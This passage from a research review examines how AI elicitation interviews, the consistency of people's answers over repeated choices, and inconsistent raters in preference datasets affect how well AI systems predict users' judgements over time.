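In the GATE study, people judged a fixed set of cases without seeing the predictions. A company testing a shopping assistant would more likely show people the assistant's recommendations and count how many they accept. The interview could then affect the score in another way, because people may judge a recommendation differently if the system has asked them questions first.

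Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Two of the three plans each person received broke a requirement written on the screen. For example, a plan might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but have it arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one.

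| Share of plans accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 46% | 60% |
| Correct plans | 61% | 76% |
| Plans with a mistake | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They felt better understood by the assistant and saw less need to double-check its plans, though they did not trust it significantly more. They accepted 60 per cent of the faulty plans when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it concerned something else.

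Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the questions led to plans that suited people better. The plans followed people's answers where the assistant had asked, and the remaining options were chosen at random. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable plan. It also measured acceptance, not whether anyone's preferences had changed. But people also became more likely to let through mistakes that a better fit does not fix, such as a late delivery. A study that measured success by acceptance would have counted those cases in the interview's favor.

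Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, found a related effect long before language models could conduct interviews. The experiments varied how easily people could identify the preferences they had stated during measurement. When this was easy, people were more likely to choose the recommendation that best matched their measured preferences. The effect appeared only among novices, and it went away when Kramer made the stated preferences harder to identify. This suggests that people with little experience of a product use their earlier answers as a guide to what they want. An interview in plain language makes those answers very easy to identify, especially if the transcript stays on the screen.

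The way people are questioned also affects how well a recommendation seems to fit. Gretzel and Fesenmaier (2006), in *Persuasion in Recommender Systems*, found that people judged the value of the process by its relevance, openness, length and the effort it took, and that this judgment affected how well they thought the recommendation suited them.

### A before-and-after experiment

Some studies have measured people's opinions before and after a conversation with a language model. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) did this with participants' self-rated attitudes to self-driving vehicles. The average rating did not change significantly, and most people moved by one point or not at all. This is a reason to doubt that a short conversation usually changes opinions dramatically. But without a group that skipped the conversation, we can't tell how many of the one-point moves would have happened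 anyway. In Jenke and King's surveys, after all, an average of 23 per cent of people switched their answer within a single sitting.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) is a preregistered experiment with a control group. Participants first gave their views on a set of policy proposals from one of 12 topics. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the topic with one of six language models or to the control group. They wanted to see whether the models change attitudes in the same way as organized deliberation among citizens does. The models acted as discussion partners, however, and a person may respond differently to an interviewer that only asks questions.

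A similar experiment could show whether elicitation interviews produce the answers they predict:

1. Participants judge a set of test cases before anything else happens. Half of each group skips this step, because people who remember their early judgements may simply repeat them.
2. The researchers assign people at random to an interview, a written prompt or an unrelated task of the same length. They also randomize the questions. In a study of bread theft, one interviewer might ask mostly about hungry families and another mostly about shopkeepers' losses.
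3. Everyone judges the cases again, without access to the transcript.
4. Everyone returns a few weeks later and judges them once more.

The unrelated task would show how often people change their answers when nobody has asked them about the subject. Randomizing the questions would keep opposite changes from cancelling out, because the researchers would know in advance which way each interviewer should push. If people who talked about hungry families became more lenient than people who talked about shopkeepers, the questions must have caused the difference. The last session would show whether that difference lasts.

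Researchers could also score each transcript against the judgements people made both before and after the interview. For the indifferent science readers, the predictor would score 0.68 on the later judgements but only 0.5 on the earlier ones. The tennis player's scores would show no such gap, because someone who forgets to mention tennis in a written prompt will still say yes to a headline about it before the interview. An interview that brings out a real interest should therefore improve both scores, while one that creates an interest should improve only the later one.

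The experiment would not have to be very large. If 23 per cent of judgements changed after the unrelated task and 30 per cent after an interview, researchers would need about 620 judgements per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 40 people per group judging 16 articles each, or somewhat more because one person's judgements are not independent. The GATE study had 30 or 31 people in each of its article groups.

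## Whether people give the same answer twice

The best evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from choice tasks and ratings, not from language-model interviews. Apart from a two-week retest of interviewed participants, researchers have rarely asked people the same questions again after an elicitation interview. In the most detailed study of repeated choices, people changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time.

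Much of this also applies to interviews, because the held-out judgements in elicitation studies are choices and ratings too. Inconsistent answers therefore limit how well any predictor can do, however good the interview was. The choice studies can't show whether people would give the same interview answers a week later. An open-ended question lets people state a general rule, which may be more stable than their judgement on a close case, or may only reflect what came to mind that day.

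### Kidney patients who come up again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their number of dependents, the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their drinking and any past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and made 60 choices in each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, so someone who completed all five answered each of these ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to spot.

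Some of the repeated comparisons were much harder than others. In an easy one, seven of the eight facts favored the second patient, and the first did better only on years of life gained, with 15 against 10. In a hard one, the facts were split evenly, with four favoring each patient. One patient had more dependents and would gain more years, but had committed two serious crimes and spent less time on the waiting list.

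Response stability is how often a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 scores 0.8. With two options, the lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who answered by tossing a coin would probably score higher, because ten tosses usually split unevenly. Coin tosses would average about 0.62 over ten showings and 0.66 over six, so a score of 0.8 is closer to chance than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

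Keswani and colleagues analyzed the 404 people in their kidney study who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on hard ones. Any two of a person's answers will differ more often than this. If someone has a stability of 0.8 and considers the question afresh each time, two answers will disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so their retest agreement is 68 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the 23 per cent switching rate in Jenke and King's surveys would mean that respondents departed from their usual answers about 13 per cent of the time, which is in the middle of the kidney study's range.

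*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study of kidney choices, had similar results. Boerstler and colleagues ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analyzed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. The paper reports that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but its detailed results show rates of 10 to 14 per cent for the four comparisons that divided people most. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment never changed an answer to a repeated comparison.

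### Why hard choices change more

Accidental selections explain very little of this inconsistency. In the larger experiment, people had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't explain it well either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one comparison, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give a different answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one.

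Both research teams also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as OPEN. People changed their answers more often when the weights gave the two patients similar totals. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how difficult people find a choice and how many facts they consider. But the evidence counts more against carelessness than against randomness, because noise would also produce the link with difficulty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, answers are less consistent when the totals are close, even if the weights never change.

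Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference is another possible cause. Like OPEN's users, the participants had to choose one of the two options, so they could not express indifference.

The most informative questions are often close calls, because almost everyone answers the easy ones the same way. This is a problem for interviewers that choose their own questions, because people are also most likely to change their answers to close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the value of choosing questions adaptively depends partly on how much people's preferences and responses vary. A system like OPEN allows for some inconsistency, but if it allowed for too little, it would give too much weight to answers to close calls.

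### Whether people change how they decide

Someone may give steady answers to six comparisons while changing how they weigh the facts in general. To check for this, Keswani and colleagues used each session's 60 answers to train a simple statistical model of the person's decisions. They then ran the models from two sessions on the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability measures how often the two models agree, adjusted for chance. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

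A model trained on 60 answers is imprecise, so two models of the same person will disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences haven't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88 per cent of pairs, compared with about 80 per cent for real people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions might therefore have occurred even if the person's preferences hadn't changed. Models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person. Keswani and colleagues' measure corrects for chance agreement but not for the models' imprecision.

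They divided participants into four groups, depending on whether each person was above or below the median on each kind of stability:

| Repeated answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them | Simplifying |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complicated approach | Simplifying |
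| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change | Steady but noisy |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights | Reweighting, or answering more randomly |

The evidence for simplifying is fairly good, because a constant amount of noise would not make the models trained on people's answers simpler from one session to the next. Reweighting is harder to establish, because noise alone could put someone in the last group. A model trained on erratic answers tends to spread its weights over many facts and to produce different weights each time. The measure of changing weights also sums the changes between sessions, so it can only grow. People in the last group decided faster than the steady but noisy group, which fits inattention as well as a change of priorities.

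The groups may also partly reflect who stayed in the study. Overall model stability is the sum of the scores for four pairs of successive sessions, but only 132 people completed all five. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early would have lower totals and be more likely to count as unstable.

### Predicting people who change their answers

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well several AI models could predict choices they had held back from training. For small neural networks trained on one person at a time, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. For GPT-2, an older language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so the smaller difference doesn't mean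 that it predicted unstable people's choices better.

Some of this difference was inevitable, because inconsistent answers are harder to predict and the researchers had sorted people into groups partly by how well models from different sessions agreed. The results over time are more informative. When a network trained on one session predicted choices in later ones, its error rate in the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant for three of the four possible training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. The regression for networks trained on the first session implies a rise of a few percentage points over the remaining sessions. The other groups showed smaller changes.

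Constant noise would make a network equally inaccurate the next day and the next week, so the rise in inaccuracy suggests that some people's way of deciding drifted. Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average to do so. An elicitation study that tests its predictions right after the interview would miss any such drift.

### Noise, learning or a change of values

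Suppose someone is shown the same two patients ten times and asked each time which should get a kidney. They choose the patient with children the first four times and the other patient the last six. They might have found the two equally deserving and picked at random. They might have learned through practice that they care more about waiting time. They might also have got tired and stopped reading the line about dependents, or come to believe that having children should not give anyone priority.

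A record of choices doesn't show why a person's answers changed, but an AI system's response should depend on the reason. It could average the answers if the differences were noise, but it should follow the later ones if the person had learned something or changed their values. If the person had become tired, the earlier answers would be better.

The timing of the changes could help explain why people's answers change. If answers are noisy, two answers from the same session should differ about as often as two given a week apart. If people make a lasting change, their answers should mostly agree within a session but differ between early and late sessions. Converse used similar reasoning when he compared three interviews over four years. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated comparison twice per session, so their data would allow this test, but they do not report it.

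Even a lasting change could come from fatigue, because a tired participant may adopt a shortcut and keep using it. The people who came to rely on fewer facts might have been tired, or they might have been forming a settled preference, as Hoeffler and Ariely's listeners seem to have done. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

An interviewer has an advantage over a list of choices because they can ask for reasons, but people don't always know their reasons. In the choice-blindness experiments by Hall and colleagues, participants fluently defended answers they had never given. Giving consistent answers also doesn't guarantee that someone can explain them. In the kidney study, participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched the weights inferred from their choices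 least well among people with stable answers, who tended to claim that more facts mattered than their choices reflected. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in writing.

Some preferences may settle quickly with use. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), three people used a system that builds software interfaces and asks for their input along the way. Several of their preferences about how the system should ask, such as how noticeable its questions were, settled by the second of six or seven sessions. Two of the three later changed their minds about how rough a draft they wanted to see. With so few people, these results only justify further study.

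### Who stayed, and who was deciding

Of the 1,410 people in Keswani and colleagues' study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of these completed three or more sessions. The published rates of changed answers therefore leave out two thirds of the attentive participants. If people who return for more sessions are also more careful, the rates are too low for the whole population. They could be too high if people with firm views were more likely to get bored and leave. The researchers could check for these biases, because even people who attended only one session answered each of the six comparisons twice.

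The participants were also members of the public, who had no patients to treat and whose answers had no consequences. Doctors who regularly make these decisions may have settled rules, just as the mother who had already owned a heavy pushchair knew what she wanted. The kidney results probably apply better to unfamiliar moral questions, such as GATE's bread-theft cases, than to whether a regular reader likes tennis articles. The sessions were too close together to show the slow changes that a five-month relabelling study such as *DRACULA* could detect.

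### Repeated ratings in two AI datasets

Researchers can also look for repeated questions in existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate the replies. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings, because placing a reply on a scale is harder than choosing between two. The nuclear-reactor ratings come from PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of 150 requests, many of them deliberately borderline.

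Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical replies. In most of the others, the person had rated two different replies to the same prompt and may have liked one more. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings came from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points. This is a fairer estimate, but it still combines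 the effect of wording with ordinary inconsistency.

The time between repeated ratings in PRISM is also unclear. After the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, so some of the identical replies may have been on the screen together. Large differences in those ratings would still be odd, but they would not measure stability over days or weeks.

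*PRISM-X*, a follow-up that brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later, has a cleaner comparison within a single sitting. Participants talked to four models, rated each conversation and then ranked the models. They ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The ratings and rankings covered the same conversations and were made close together, but the method of asking changed, as it did in Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting experiments.

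The returning participants also saw the description of ideal AI behavior that they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that general statements may be more stable than individual ratings. But it is easier to agree with an old description than to write the same one again, and 47 per cent of participants edited theirs. Asking them to write a new description before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

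### What is lost by removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated questions. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among requests picked at random from everything that person had rated, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent. They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each request, and classed the request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

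The size of the effect is uncertain. In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent raters counted, which would be 11.3 per cent of 150, and for another 11 when only the less consistent raters counted. Together these make 28 requests, or about 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

The measure may penalize careful raters. Suppose that three requests concern privacy, one harmless, one doubtful and one dangerous. A rater who reacts to the theme might give each of them 80, while one who reads them closely might give 10, 50 and 90. The second rater has the higher ratio and would be more likely to be removed. This could happen in PluriHarms, because Li, Mire and colleagues wrote the requests to range from harmless to harmful. It could also help explain why the more consistent raters' harm ratings were 13 points higher on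 average, since someone who reacts to an alarming theme will give high ratings even to its harmless requests.

Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as information about the raters' values. They found that people who had experienced more toxic behavior online tended to rate requests as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore not exclude any particular demographic group, but it could still exclude people who think about the requests in a similar way.

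The kidney studies suggest that this could happen with repeated questions too. People with less stable answers tended to take more facts into account, so dropping them would leave a group that decides more simply. Some of the people dropped would be careless, but others would have found the choice hard.

Easy questions can distinguish careless raters from those who are unsure. Boerstler and colleagues' participants were almost perfectly consistent on easy comparisons and changed their answers mainly on controversial ones, whereas careless people would have been inconsistent on both. A researcher could remove raters who contradict themselves on easy questions, keep those who waver only on hard ones, and treat their answers to the hard ones as uncertain.

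## Whether elicited preferences predict later judgements

In the GATE and OPEN studies, people judged the test cases minutes after elicitation, so the scores measure how well a session predicts decisions in the same sitting, but a news filter has to work for months. Other studies, with gaps of two weeks, five months and almost two years, suggest that much of what people reveal about themselves stays useful. None of them used a short interview about a specific task, so they give only indirect evidence about how long GATE's results would last.

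The scores could fall after a delay if people lose a view they formed during the session, change their minds, or want something different because their circumstances have changed. In the kidney study, a model's errors rose within days for the participants with the least stable answers.

### A two-hour interview and two surveys

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants then took a personality test, played five games for money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as public spending, abortion and trust in institutions. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

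The interviews began with the person's life story and moved on to family, health, work, money, religion and politics. Park and colleagues chose a script that sociologists outside their team had written for another project, so that the interviews would not favor the questions they planned to predict. The AI interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and added an average of 82 follow-ups based on the answers. The study therefore tested whether a model can predict someone's opinions from a lot of general information about their life, while GATE tested whether asking about a subject helps a model predict decisions on that subject.

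The current version of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, mainly uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the predictor instead of GPT-4o, which the 2024 version used. The researchers also removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview, which left 150.

The table shows the percentage of survey answers that Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly from different kinds of information. To calculate normalised accuracy, the researchers divided the model's first-wave accuracy for each person by that person's retest agreement, then averaged the results.

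| Information given to the model | First-wave answers | Normalised | Second-wave answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 70.7 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 88 | 68.5 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 88 | 67.7 |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4 | 77 | 60.3 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 | 76 | 59.5 |

Participants gave the same answer in both waves 79.5 per cent of the time.

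Park and colleagues' main results use first-wave answers, which people gave in the same phase of the study as the interview. They used the second wave mostly to measure how consistent people were. When they also scored the predictions against second-wave answers as a check, the accuracy of the interview-based predictions fell by only about one percentage point. This is the best available evidence on whether an interview predicts later judgements.

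The losses were larger when the model had people's other survey answers, at 1.6 points for the survey alone and 2.1 points for the survey and interview together. Predictions from demographic details hardly changed. One likely explanation is that answers given on the same day share temporary influences. For example, someone in a gloomy mood might express little confidence in Congress or the press, and a model could use one answer to predict the other, but the mood would have passed two weeks later. A life story depends less on the day it is told, which may be why predictions from the interview alone lost less.

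The real loss over two weeks may be larger than these figures show, because people had already answered the same questions once and may have remembered their answers. For 108 of 131 questions, the correlation between their answers two weeks apart was higher than the reliability other researchers had estimated from long-term surveys. Park and colleagues suggest that memory or the online format may have contributed. Saving some questions for the second wave would have avoided the memory problem.

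### Interviews, surveys and written paragraphs

The 2024 version concluded that interviews worked better than surveys for this purpose. With GPT-4o, predictions had a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent when based on interviews and 76 per cent when based on people's survey, personality and game answers. In the current version, interviews and survey answers predict first-wave answers equally well, and interviews predict second-wave answers slightly better.

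The survey-based predictor now sees more closely related questions, which is a more likely reason for this change than the new model. In 2024, the researchers withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, but they now withhold only the questions being asked. To predict someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, the model can see what they said about sex between young teenagers. The new model probably isn't the main reason, because GPT-4o's interview and survey scores are also within a point of each other in the current version.

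The written paragraphs somewhat resemble user-written prompts. Participants described themselves as they might to a stranger, and the model did no better with these paragraphs than with a few demographic details. This fits GATE's finding that people leave out useful information when they write unaided. However, a short paragraph takes much less effort than a two-hour interview, and nobody told the writers which opinions the model would predict. When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Predictions from the equivalent of 24 minutes of interview were still much more accurate than those from the paragraph, though most people would spend less than 24 minutes writing one.

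Much of the accuracy comes from knowing how people in general answer. On 132 of the questions, always predicting the sample's most common answer would have been right 57.2 per cent of the time. Using the interview raised this to 68.2 per cent, and people matched their own earlier answers 78.8 per cent of the time. The interview therefore closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency.

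The interviews helped more with facts than with opinions. On facts and behavior, such as home ownership, the interview-based predictions were right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 85 per cent at which people repeated their own answers. On social and moral attitudes, the figures were 65 and 79 per cent. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely on what people with similar lives tend to think.

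### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

Normalised accuracy adjusts for inconsistency in people's own answers. If someone repeats only 80 per cent of their answers, it would be unfair to expect a model to predict all of them. However, 80 per cent is not necessarily the most a model could achieve, and a normalised accuracy of 100 per cent does not necessarily mean perfect prediction.

If a person gives their usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90 per cent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, at random, their retest agreement is 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that always gives the person's usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110 per cent.

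The person does worse than the predictor because both of their answers contain random errors, while the predictor always gives the usual answer. The same calculation for other levels of response stability gives:

| How often the person gives their usual answer | Retest agreement | Best possible accuracy | Best possible normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 115% |
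| 70% | 58% | 70% | 121% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 118% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retest agreement equals the best score a predictor could achieve only for people who never change their answers and people who answer at random. Converse's two-part model of public opinion puts everyone in one of these groups, so under that model retest agreement is the ceiling. The ceiling is higher if people instead have real views but answer somewhat erratically, as Jenke and King believe. If every question in Park and colleagues' survey had two options and everyone were equally erratic, a retest agreement of 79.5 per cent would imply that people gave their usual answer about 88 per cent of the time, and a perfect predictor would score about 88 per cent. In Converse's model, it would score only 79.5 per cent. The interview's 69.4 per cent is well below both, but how much it could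 improve depends on why people change their answers.

Real changes of mind also raise normalised accuracy without any improvement in the predictor. If someone changes their view between the two waves, their retest agreement falls, but a prediction of their first answer stays just as accurate. Memory has the opposite effect, because people who repeat an answer they remember look more consistent than they would if they thought about the question again.

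Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 per cent. GPT-4o predicted marital status correctly for 97 per cent of people, a normalised accuracy of 102 per cent. The interview had asked about marital status directly, so the model could match people's first survey answers slightly better than their own second answers did.

When the model had both the interview and survey answers, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.86 with people's personality trait scores, compared with 0.95 between people's own two tests. Yet the normalised score was 1.00, which seems to mean that the model matched people's own consistency. The researchers calculated a ratio for each person before averaging, so a few people with low retest correlations could have raised the average a lot.

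A normalised score also looks high even when a model has no information about the individual. Always giving the most common survey answer would score about 73 per cent by this measure (57.2 / 78.8). The current version of the paper puts the raw accuracy and the retest figure side by side in the main text and moves the normalised scores to the supplement, which makes the results easier to interpret.

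### Choices with money at stake

The five games provide a harder test because they measure what people do rather than their stated opinions. In one, participants received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, they decided how much of $4 to put into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among four people. Participants knew their choices could affect a bonus payment.

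The interviews did little to help the model predict who would be generous. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.11 when the model was given the interview and 0.04 when it was given demographic details, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart. The model's average error with the interview was no smaller than if it had predicted the average choice for everyone.

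Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. The model also tended to predict choices that earned more money than the ones people made. The interview script didn't ask how people would divide money with a stranger, so a more specific interview might have worked better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about judging elicitation only by people's answers about hypothetical cases, as the bread-theft study did.

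### Choosing again after five months

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied users' preferences for reports written by research agents, which are AI systems that read scientific papers to answer a question. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers chose questions that interested them. For each question, a language model suggested about eight ways to shape the report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researcher ticked the ones they wanted.

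The researchers then tested how well GPT-5 could predict which suggestions each person had ticked. They used a score called F1, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the predicted ticks that were correct.
- Recall is the share of the actual ticks that the model predicted.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balepur and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the suggestions that people ticked and those they left unticked, then averaged the two scores. People had ticked 68 per cent of the suggestions in the test set, so a model that always predicted a tick would be right 68 per cent of the time. But its F1 would be 0.81 for the ticked suggestions and 0 for the others, an average of 0.40. Random guessing scored about 0.50.

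GPT-5 scored 0.683 when it had the user's own past choices, and 0.614 when it had examples from all users. The test used the most recent questions, so past choices helped predict new ones, at least over the course of the study. After they had experience with the system, users also wrote five rules describing their ideal one. GPT-5 scored only 0.603 with these rules. In this case, a long record of labelled examples was more useful than a short written description. The study did not test interviews.

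Five months later, 18 of the users answered four of their questions again. Using their new choices to predict their old ones gave an F1 of 0.672. GPT-5, using each person's history, scored 0.664 on the same questions. At first sight, GPT-5 seems to have predicted users' choices about as well as their own later answers did, leaving little room for improvement.

However, users varied widely around the average. The F1 between old and new choices ranged from 0.434 for one person to 0.945 for another. GPT-5 scored higher than the person's own F1 for some of the people whose choices had changed most, but lower for the most consistent people. Someone whose choices are almost the same five months later clearly has preferences that a better model could learn. Each person reconsidered only about 32 suggestions, so some of the most extreme scores may be partly due to luck. GPT-5 did worse than the users'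 new choices on general suggestions, but slightly better on those based on papers the user had picked.

Here too, a predictor could score higher than the retest score of 0.672. If users had ticked half of the suggestions and all of their inconsistency were random and evenly spread, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.79. That is only a rough guide, because users ticked more than half and their consistency varied a lot.

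GPT-5 also had an easier task in one respect. It predicted choices from the original study using other choices from the same study, while users made their new choices five months later. If people's goals had changed in the meantime, this would lower the retest score without affecting GPT-5's. A system that someone keeps using would have to predict new choices from old ones, and Balepur and colleagues do not report how well this works.

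Some of the users' goals had changed. One user originally asked for a report on fall detection to start with definitions because this was "perfect for their audience". Five months later, the same user rejected the suggestion because they already knew what a fall was. The user had other readers in mind at first, but later answered for themselves. A system could not reliably infer the intended reader from any amount of past data, but an interviewer could ask who the report was for. Long-term predictions might therefore improve if a system remembered a user's lasting preferences and asked a short question about the current purpose.

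### Using feedback from two years earlier

*PRISM-X*, the follow-up to PRISM, tested whether old preferences were still useful after about 22 months. The researchers used participants' ratings from late 2023 to train new versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. In September 2025, returning participants talked to four models, and nobody knew which was which. One was a new version trained on everyone's ratings, and another was a new version that had also learned a separate adjustment for each person. The third received a description of the user in its instructions, and the fourth was the original model.

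The table shows how often people preferred each model's first reply, with 25 per cent expected by chance. It also shows how people later rated the whole conversation on a 100-point scale, compared with the original model.

| Model | First reply preferred | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adjusted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
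| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The old ratings clearly helped, even though the share of these participants who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent in the meantime. The ratings also helped in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 study had not included. But most of the benefit came from preferences that people shared. Adjusting for individual preferences added about 1.5 points to the rating, a small but statistically significant gain, and made no significant difference to which model people ranked first after the full conversations.

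Part of the explanation is that the trained models wrote longer replies, which people tended to prefer. After the researchers controlled for length, the individually adjusted model still had a significant advantage over the original, but the other trained model's advantage shrank considerably. Some of what lasted for two years was therefore a widely shared taste for fuller answers rather than individual preference.

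Written descriptions may be more useful than their poor result suggests. The models that received them wrote the shortest replies, which accounts for much of the penalty. The researchers also used fairly small models and did not optimize the instructions. A current frontier model might make much better use of the same description.

*PRISM-X* also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant from their 2023 profile, which contained their demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behavior they wanted. GPT-4o picked the person's favorite of the four models 40.1 per cent of the time when it read their real conversations from 2025, but only 32.3 per cent when it held its own conversations with the models. Always picking the individually adjusted model would have been right about a third of the time, so the second result suggests that the simulation captured almost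 nothing specific to the individual. Even the 40.1 per cent may partly reflect general tastes, such as the preference for longer replies. Giving GPT-4o another person's profile would have shown how much the right profile helped.

People's own ratings identified their favorites 68.8 per cent of the time. Both versions of the simulation did so much less often, so a simulated user is a poor substitute for asking the person. The simulated users reproduced the models' overall popularity well, although the version that read real conversations reversed the top two. They were also much more sensitive than real people to the order of the options. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 44.9 per cent of the time, while real people only slightly favored the last.

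### The missing follow-up

Nobody appears to have interviewed people about a specific task, as GATE did, and then tested the resulting predictions against their judgements weeks later. The closest studies each lack part of this. Park and colleagues interviewed people and surveyed them again later, but the interview covered their whole lives. Balepur and colleagues used a specific task and a five-month gap, but no interview. *PRISM-X* had the longest gap, but inferred preferences mainly from ratings.

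The loss may not be as small for short interviews as it was in the two-week retest. A life interview gives the predictor many facts about someone's religion, job and family, which rarely change in two weeks. A five-minute conversation about when it is acceptable to steal bread gives the predictor opinions, some of which the person may have formed only minutes earlier. The loss might be much smaller for a subject people know well, such as what they like to read.

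Such a follow-up would take fairly little time and money. In Park and colleagues' study, 72 per cent of the people the recruitment firm invited back completed the second wave, for $30 and a possible bonus. The surveys alone typically took them 50 minutes, while judging GATE's 16 articles again would take only a few. The later session should repeat the original articles, to show whether people had changed their answers, and add new ones, to show whether the interview still predicted their choices when they had no earlier answer to remember.
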